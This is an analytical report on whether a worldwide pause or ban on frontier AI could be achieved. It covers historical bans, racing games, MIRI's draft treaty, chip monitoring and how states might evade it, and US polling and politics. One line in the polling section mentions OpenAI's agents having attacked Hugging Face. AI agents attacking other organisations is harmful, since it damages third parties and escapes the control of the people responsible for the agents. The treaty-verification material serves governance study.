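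A technology that does not yet exist is also harder to define in a ban. Scharre and Lamberth, who write about military AI, observe that early bans last longer if they target a weapon's purpose. A 1995 agreement, for example, forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power. A compute threshold becomes outdated sooner. Scharre and Lamberth also compare a rule of "no AI" to countries renouncing industrialisation in the late 19th century.

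A ban on ordinary generative AI use would meet even fewer of the conditions. Sandberg's examples of failure include the American controls on encryption software, which people could copy as easily as an open-weight model. But he also notes that bans affect research and commerce more than the technologies themselves. In 2006 the United States stopped banks from processing payments to many gambling websites, which stunted the American market even though online gambling continued. Similarly, Amnesty's product ban could remove ChatGPT from sale without stopping people from running Llama at home.

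### How often societies decline valuable technologies

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that societies stop profitable technologies all the time, in reply to people who dismiss a ban on AI as impossible. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and human cloning. She also cites an American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

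AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value of technologies that people held back from. It puts the benefits of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It also estimates that vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers could have saved between 100,000 and a million lives if used against COVID-19. These are rough estimates of benefits that nobody has obtained, but they suggest that people sometimes hold back from valuable technologies.

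The strongest reply is that most of these technologies were easier to give up than AI would be. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that a country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, because nothing else could replace them, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop proliferation. All three work for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, so they have a commercial interest in calling automation inevitable.

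In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas reports that countries undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Nine countries have nuclear weapons now, so roughly 70% to 75% of those programmes did not lead to a lasting arsenal. So restraint was common even for an exceptionally powerful weapon, but the most powerful countries kept their arsenals.

Maas accepts that AI lacks some features that made restraint easier in the past. Several abandoned projects would have needed years of spending before they produced anything useful, whereas AI companies can sell each model along the way. Barnett and his colleagues concede that governments can delay a technology. That concession matters more for a moratorium than for a permanent ban, because a moratorium only has to last until researchers know how to make AI safe.

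A technology's strategic value also depends on how dangerous it is to its owner. Grace illustrates this with a game in which a country loses one unit by building AI and takes ten from its rival if it builds alone. Without any danger, building is always the better choice. If building by either country has a 50% chance of making everyone lose ten units instead, a country that builds alone can expect to lose one unit, so it should hold back if its rival does. If the rival builds, the country can expect to lose ten units by holding back and six by building.

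With these payoffs, a country should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. In between, it should do whatever its rival does. Grace made up the numbers and notes that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If the loss from a disaster is 100 units instead of ten, the lower limit falls from 45% to about 8%, slightly below the 10% median risk in the latest survey of AI researchers. Two governments that accepted that 10% estimate would then both be better off holding back, provided each trusted the other to do so.

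### Which bans people remember

Nobody has a complete list of the technologies that societies could have developed, so it is hard to say how common restraint is. Maas argues that people underestimate it because failed arms control leaves visible weapons behind, while abandoned projects get little attention. For example, few people remember the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, because nobody built it.

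But lists like Grace's can mislead in the other direction, because they collect cases of restraint and leave out the many technologies that people adopted despite objections. AI Impacts had investigated only three of its cases in detail and listed CFCs and human genetic engineering merely as plausible examples. Some projects may also have ended because they were too expensive or didn't work, so they are weak evidence that governments can stop a technology that works.

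Even famous examples of successful bans can be doubtful. Sandberg found little evidence for the comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing that people often say lasted three centuries. Secret violations can also make a failed ban look successful. In 1988 a historian could reasonably have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the Soviet scientist who exposed his country's secret violations had not yet defected.

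## Whether a worldwide halt could be verified and enforced

The Soviet Union was able to hide its germ weapons partly because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. AI inspectors would have a similar problem, since a data centre training a forbidden model looks from the outside like one running existing models for customers. But they would also have an advantage, because frontier training needs an enormous number of specialised chips that very few companies can make.

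### Why enforcement plans centre on chips

Developers need chips, data and algorithms to build a model. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, so most plans for a worldwide halt focus on the chips. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that people can stop AI, but only by targeting the chips.

A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's AI chips. A few governments could therefore cut off the supply of new AI chips.

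Frontier training also needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips working as one system, because they must share their results after every step before any of them can start the next, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. Even 100,000 H100s, older Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power, need roughly 140 megawatts including cooling, which is more power than 100,000 American homes use.

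People disagree about whether a country could hide a data centre. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* argues that data centres are hard to hide because they need so much energy and cooling. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that they are easy to hide and that only chip factories are hard to hide. The answer depends mostly on size, since a satellite can photograph the cooling equipment for 100,000 chips but not a rack in an office basement. Heavy power use shows only that the chips are busy, so inspectors would still have to go inside to find out what the chips were calculating.

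### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. Article I commits every member not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the article presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would then only have to prove that a training run was too large.

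Under Article III, an Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and each would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately, but the change would last only 30 days without the council's approval.

Article IV sets the limits on training.

| Training run | Rule |
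|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Over 10²³ operations, to modify a model that existed before the agreement | Prohibited |

A developer in the middle band would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would have to be at the site and agree in writing before training began. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

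Article V would give countries 120 days to move every large cluster of chips into declared buildings that inspectors can visit. A cluster would count as large if it has more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.

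The limit of 16 is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Further articles would require tracking new chips from the factory and checking what declared chips are used for. Taiwan complicates this because many governments don't recognise it as a country. Scher and colleagues point out that it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they suggest a similar arrangement.

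Article VIII restricts research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the inspections. The MIRI researchers call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them unavoidable, because better algorithms would let people train dangerous models on fewer chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this kind of research, so officials could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. The research restrictions are still the hardest part of the agreement to check, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper.

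Article X provides for challenge inspections, which are visits to sites where a country suspects violations. Under Article III, the Executive Council approves these inspections, and its proactive decisions require consensus. If the consensus rule applies to inspections, China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by encouraging both countries to keep spying on each other with satellites and other means.

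Members would first try to settle disputes under Article XI. If that failed, Article XII would allow "protective actions", which would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the violator's AI work. Disruption would be easier once the violator's chips were in a few known buildings, and the threat of it might deter a small country. The threat is much less credible against the United States or China, because an attack on either one's data centres could start a nuclear war, so the agreement could survive only as long as both countries supported it.

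Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice beneficial AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and hurt companies and financial markets. They also acknowledge that governments could misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but think a race to superintelligence is more likely to lead to dictatorship. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary and concede that neither government currently wants one.

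The draft also leaves the chips intact, so a country that abandoned the agreement could resume training quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and their supply chain, but they chose the weaker option so that people could keep using existing AI. *AI breakout time* suggests accounting for this trade-off by setting the limit according to how long a skilled team would need to break out of the pause.

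### How governments could lose control of the chips

Another MIRI paper, *The Closing Window*, identifies 15 developments that would weaken governments' ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms, new methods that need less training compute, the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of a model that acts autonomously |
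| Difficult to reverse | Chips too scattered to track, chip production in more places, training spread across many small sites, failed research restrictions, dependence on AI, geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Tampering with monitoring equipment, the political influence of AI companies, refusal of inspections, weak deterrence |

Chips already sold are the most immediate problem. Fithian thinks governments could find most of them because companies that buy expensive equipment declare it to reduce their taxes. That is a good reason to expect a nearly complete register in the United States, but smuggled chips have no such records. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Those chips were scattered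 among many buyers, but at the central estimate they would together outnumber the 100,000 in Fithian's estimate for Astra.

A developer could also spread a training run across many sites, each below the limit. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the limit on their size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Reaching 100,000 chips would take 6,250 clusters of 16, and somebody would probably notice the purchases. In five months at 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 500 times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. A run just above that limit would need far fewer clusters, so inspectors could enforce a halt at the level of Astra much more easily than one at 10²⁴.

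Better algorithms gradually remove that advantage. *The Closing Window* gives estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year for how fast the necessary compute falls. At the threefold rate, in a little under six years a developer could use 10²⁴ operations to match a model that now needs 5 × 10²⁶. At the sixtyfold rate, this would be possible in about 18 months.

Open-weight models are even harder to control, because a model that needs 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A company that deleted a dangerous model could not easily prove to a foreign government that no copies remained.

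*The Closing Window* recommends acting early because people may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, so governments could register the chips now, keep chip production concentrated and develop better monitoring. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Shivam reports in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for such tools.

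*The Closing Window* claims that its recommendations would require relatively little sacrifice today. That seems right for a chip register, which people could support without wanting a halt. The claim is more doubtful for measures that would stop companies from publishing models or researchers from improving algorithms, because both activities are useful now and the danger is still disputed.

### Chips that run models but cannot practically train them

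In October 2026 Fithian, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than 20 other researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The new chips would lack some of the operations that training needs, and manufacturers could also restrict them to approved models. In the most extreme version, the model's parameters would be built into the circuit. Countries would register and monitor the old chips, and retire them as the new ones arrived.

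The idea is technically plausible because training and inference put different demands on a chip. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, point out that generating text takes a lot of memory but little calculation, so ordinary AI chips use less than a tenth of their arithmetic capacity for it. A chip with much less arithmetic capacity could therefore still serve customers well. The pause would also make model-specific chips more attractive, since no new model would make them obsolete.

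One objection is that the plan depends on monitoring the old chips for years, and the tools for this aren't ready. A 2025 workshop paper, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, found open questions about building such checks into chips. Fithian accepts that the tools need time but thinks the scale of frontier training compensates for this. To get well beyond Astra, a country would have to divert hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while convincing everyone else that the chips were doing something else.

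Ten years of better algorithms could undermine that answer. If the compute needed for a training run fell threefold every year, it would fall about 59,000-fold in a decade, and a run that now needs 100,000 chips would need two. If the compute only halved each year, the run would need 98. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. But the proposal needs some limit on research as well, or a much shorter pause. Fithian and Holliday themselves say that the pause's length would depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

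Training also includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task before the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters. Inference-only chips could generate those attempts, so a secret project would need fewer training chips. Restricting each chip to approved models would help prevent this, but it would also make flaws in those models harder to fix. If the parameters were built into the chip's circuits, correcting a dangerous flaw could mean replacing the chip.

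China or the United States could also try to build a separate supply chain. Fithian thinks this would be hard to do secretly and that other countries could greatly slow an open attempt. But he thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one. The researchers studied only the case in which both countries want to pause if each can check on the other. Their proposal could make such an agreement easier to keep, but it doesn't give either country a reason to sign.

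### Halting training or banning use

A halt to frontier training would leave existing services such as ChatGPT running. Investors sold chip shares in September when AI executives called for a slowdown, but analysts told the Los Angeles Times (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026) that companies could keep serving customers with existing models. One of them, Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected no "material slowdown" in growth. A long halt would cost companies more because they would have no improved models to sell.

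A worldwide ban on using generative AI would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to check millions of ordinary computers instead of a few hundred large sites. A single government can get a hosted product such as ChatGPT off its market, as Italy did, but it can't do the same with a model people have already downloaded.

A complete halt to training is also simpler to check than a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference, so any training would be a violation. Under a slowdown, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted training from training that was slightly too fast. Rival countries that didn't trust the monitoring at all could switch off their chips and let each other confirm that the power was disconnected. That would be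 very reliable, but it would also prevent existing models from running on those chips.

Governments can limit a halt to training, which is easier to control than use, only while existing models are safe enough to leave running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that if developers have already trained a dangerous system, governments would need to control inference. They would then face most of the problems of a ban on use. This is the best practical argument for halting early, though it won't seem urgent to people who think current models are nowhere near dangerous.

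### When a country would rather race

Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, signed the employees' statement because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Game theory can show when refusing to stop alone is rational.

Suppose countries A and B can each pause or race towards superintelligence. A country that wins the race gains 10 units and its rival loses 10. If only one country races, it wins unless its AI causes a catastrophe, which has a 10% chance. If both race, each is equally likely to win, but they take less care and the chance of catastrophe rises to 15%. In a catastrophe, each country loses 50 units and neither wins. The table shows the average result for A, then for B.

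| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −14, 4 |
| A races | 4, −14 | −7.5, −7.5 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B races, A loses 7.5 by racing and 14 by pausing. Racing is therefore better for each of them whatever the other does. Both race and lose 7.5, although each would have lost nothing if both had paused.

The result changes if the countries expect a catastrophe to be worse. If each would lose 120 units in a catastrophe, a country that races alone loses 3 on average, so neither wants to break a mutual pause. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race, because it would lose an average of 18 by racing and 21 by pausing. With these odds, racing is better whatever the rival does if each country would lose less than 90 units in a catastrophe, and pausing is better whatever the rival does if each would lose more than 180. Between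 those figures, as in Grace's game, each country should do whatever it expects the other to do.

Inspections can make a pause stable even when the loss from a catastrophe is only 50 units. Suppose B will resume racing if it catches A cheating in time. A gains 4 if it escapes detection and loses 7.5 if it is caught, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds about 35%. Inspectors must be likely to find a serious violation before it succeeds, but they don't have to find every hidden chip.

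*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more detailed game in which one country is ahead. It finds that a mutual pause is more likely to hold when countries expect more harm from losing control of AI and when the winner gains less of an advantage. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither country can be confident of winning. Racing is most attractive when the two are nearly level. If the leader is far ahead and fears a catastrophe, it may pause while the other country cuts corners to overtake it.

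These conditions are useful, but the model doesn't show whether they hold today. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, includes only two countries, and leaves out the difficulty of checking compliance. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

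A stable pause can also become less stable over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if countries keep adding chips during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the old frontier sooner. Suppose a forbidden model needs 100,000 chips for six months, and a country can secretly divert a tenth of its chips. It would need six months if it had a million chips, but only about two if it had three million, so it might finish between inspections. The hardwired pause is designed to avoid this by ensuring that new chips would not help a cheat much.

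The unused computing power could also make AI advance very quickly once a pause ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) modelled this and found that an early pause could still reduce the overall risk. In one scenario, a 12-month pause lowered the risk if it began within about the first 13 months, but raised it if it began later, because the company then held a more dangerous AI model during the pause. The cutoff depends on the paper's assumptions, including how much danger faster development adds.

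Countries could start with a smaller agreement. Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Amodei considers a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible, followed by testing before release and then a speed limit on self-improvement. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. That would reduce the temptation to cheat, but *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that he concedes a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable.

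### Whether China would defect

Opponents of an American slowdown say it would let Chinese companies overtake American ones, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). If the United States paused alone, China would probably catch up fairly soon. Scher and colleagues' estimate of about six months is close to Epoch AI's early 2026 calculation that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

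Catching up is easier than pulling ahead, though, because followers can learn from published research and from using the leaders' models. To go much further, Chinese companies would need a lot more computing power. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone, but that could change. The Institute for Progress estimated that unrestricted exports of one Nvidia chip, the H200, would shrink the American lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times China's computing power. According to Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, Chinese companies are also trying to make more chips at home and are reportedly obtaining controlled ones illegally.

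China would find it harder to break a verified agreement than to race while the United States paused alone. A secret project on the scale of Astra would take a larger share of China's chips than of America's, so the missing capacity would be easier to notice in China. China could still cheat by using better algorithms to train a smaller model, or by stockpiling undeclared chips before the agreement began.

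China's incentive to cheat would depend partly on what the agreement froze. If it kept every company at its present level, China would have to accept second place, much as the Soviet Union would have under the Baruch Plan. If it let Chinese companies catch up to a fixed limit, China would have more reason to join, but the United States would lose its lead. Chinese observers also have reason to doubt American motives. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University, notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June only days after reportedly filing to go public.

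An agreement between the two powers would not be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues expect that the next country would need a couple of years to catch up. But David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is only about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an NPR report that WKAR republished. He has an interest in making the gap look small, and the institute would struggle to go much further if it couldn't buy new chips. Still, his estimate is a reason to bring other countries into the agreement early.

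The United States has better models and far more chips than China, so for now it could gain more from a secret training run. Chinese negotiators would therefore have at least as much reason as American ones to insist on inspections. This gap doesn't show that China would comply with a halt.

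## Whether voters and governments would support a ban

Even if inspectors could verify a halt, governments would have to agree to one, and elected governments would need voters to accept it. American opinion matters most because the leading AI companies are American. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI repeatedly since 2025.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about the Sanders-Casar proposal to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

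About a week later, CBS News and YouGov asked about AI in general. Very few respondents wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Respondents preferred to slow it down, and more of them wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it.

These results are compatible, since someone who wants to keep ChatGPT but never wants superintelligence could give both answers. But the Data for Progress question combined a pause with a ban, so the 68% doesn't show how many people would support either one alone. Some of the 68% may also know little about what AI can do. In a survey commissioned by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under half of American adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people.

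Many voters opposed superintelligence before the 2026 incidents. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that 63% of voters in a 2023 poll said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence.

The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast hardly changed between February and September 2026. It was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 65% around the start of June, according to YouGov (2026). In late September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, it was 64% in an AP-NORC poll covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). So the summer's incidents don't seem to have created the worry.

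Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart on the pace of AI. YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports figures of 76% and 54% from the AP-NORC poll. Differences in wording and samples could explain some of that change.

A ban on ordinary chatbots would probably be much less popular than a ban on superintelligence. In a March poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of adults said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in October found that 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

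Support also depends on how a question presents China. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach. But "careful" development is easy to support, and Fox didn't ask whether America should stop while China continued. The 2023 poll tested five versions of the argument that America should build powerful AI before China does, and a majority rejected each one. In the CBS poll, however, most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

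Support might fall if pollsters mentioned the economic cost of a ban. Most adults in the AP-NORC poll considered economic growth a highly important goal for AI policy. But many people don't expect a ban to make them poorer. YouGov found that more Americans expected AI to harm the economy than to help it, and in the CBS poll, worry about jobs was especially common among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. A truck driver who expects to lose his job to a self-driving truck may see a ban as an economic benefit. Pollsters could test support better by asking people whether they would accept slower growth or a delayed cancer drug in exchange for a ban.

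| Survey | Date | People asked | Who ran or commissioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | A left-leaning polling firm |
| CBS News | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | CBS News, with YouGov |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | Adults | The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | Adults | The two news organisations, with Ipsos |
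| YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | Adults | *The Economist*, with YouGov |
| Quinnipiac University | March 2026 | Adults | The university |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | Adults | Pew, a non-profit |
| Fox News | December 2025 | Registered voters | Fox News |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | Adults | The institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence |
| AI Policy Institute | September 2023 | 1,118 adults | The institute, a think tank that favours regulation, with YouGov |

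The 63% and 68% figures on preventing or banning superintelligence both come from organisations with a political leaning. The news organisations' polls are better evidence that Americans want slower development, but slowing development is a weaker demand than a ban.

### Votes on data centres

Sanders proposed a national moratorium on data centres before he proposed the superintelligence ban. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. Its definition covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with very power-dense server racks or liquid cooling.

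The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met several conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release and ensure that workers share in the gains from AI. They would also have to prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, and let nearby communities reject them. The bill would use construction permits to press Congress into licensing AI. Companies could still train new models in their existing data centres, though they probably could not replace the old chips with better ones.

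The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws, so the ban would initially affect allies such as Britain as well as China.

Local voters have gone further than Congress. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota.

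Other reports give different numbers. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026) reports that about 33 restrictive measures passed, out of about 45 measures in total. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) gives "at least 33" out of 41, but the 33 looks like an early count. National Law Review's figures are more reliable because they cover all 41 results. For the whole of 2026, Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted 46 decisions out of 47 for tighter limits (Chen, 2026, *Election results 2026*).

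Many of the measures are much milder than a ban. Several apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days. Others are strict. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Granville and Piqua in Ohio approved outright bans. One Kansas measure forbids, for ten years, data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

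These votes are weak evidence of support for banning AI. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, said people kept bringing up utility bills and data centres. Others worried about noise, water and the loss of farmland. People can object to a data centre near their home even if they use ChatGPT every day, or welcome one for the property tax it pays even if they fear superintelligence. A local ban may also only move the data centre to the next county.

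The ABC poll suggests the same thing. About two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres, but only a third saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. Even if everyone in that third opposed data centres, about half of the opponents would not see a high risk of extinction.

The places that voted weren't a random sample of the country either. Citizens started more than half of the measures, so opponents were already organised where many of the votes took place. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) stresses that 21 of the restrictions were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. Cato, a libertarian think tank, opposes a national ban, but it is right about the concentration. Opposition to data centres isn't limited to Ohio, though, since the ABC poll was national.

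The votes could still slow AI down, even if voters did not intend that. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Texas could matter more than any of the towns. *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026) reports that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Greg Abbott, has called for an immediate moratorium.

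### Congress after the November elections

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate. It cites the Associated Press as reporting that they took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans. The new Congress meets in January 2027.

The election wasn't mainly about AI. Capital B cites a poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, but the wording doesn't distinguish voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about human extinction. Hashim thinks AI decided few people's votes outside certain local contests, but he still considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before.

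The Sanders-Casar bill is still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House version, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1", according to The Standard.

She is unlikely to get the votes she needs. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump can veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The day after the election, Hashim wrote that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With those totals, a united party would need four Republican senators to pass the bill, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

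Democrats aren't united either. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate committee that received the bill, has proposed enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). Other Democrats favour licences, charters, taxes or developer liability for harm. National Law Review expects hearings and demands for documents to come first, and considers bipartisan measures on children's online safety and chip exports the most likely to pass. Congress could also attach AI rules to a budget or defence bill that the president would find hard to veto.

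A federal moratorium on data centres has similar problems. Michael Strobaek, chief investment officer of the Swiss bank Lombard Odier, expects that Trump would veto one immediately (The National, *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?*, 2026). Supporters of a superintelligence ban may therefore do better to aim for the next presidential election. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives already see the issue as a priority for potential Democratic candidates.

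### The White House and its voluntary accord

Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the technology was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so his promises to protect it also cover ordinary chatbots.

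On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Pointer describes it as voluntary. No court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Outside auditors could still discover problems that a company had missed or hidden. But a company that ignored its auditor would face only embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the president, who doesn't want development to slow down. Under the accord, voters would also have to trust the companies, and only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, according to Gallup (2026). They don't trust politicians much more. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and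 39% trusted neither party to do a better job than the other.

### What other governments have said

Several leaders asked for more control over AI when the UN General Assembly opened in September. In *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

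In its headline, the institute says world leaders called to "rein in" the superintelligence race, but it doesn't report any of them calling for a ban. "Responsible pacing" could mean a long pause or a few extra weeks of testing, so leaders who disagree about a halt can all support it. Aguirre wanted more, including licences before development and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

Macron and Stubb lead EU countries but don't speak for the EU as a whole. The EU's position is clearest from its AI Act, which doesn't stop companies from training more capable models. This year's amendments tightened some rules and postponed others, so the EU isn't moving steadily towards halting AI development.

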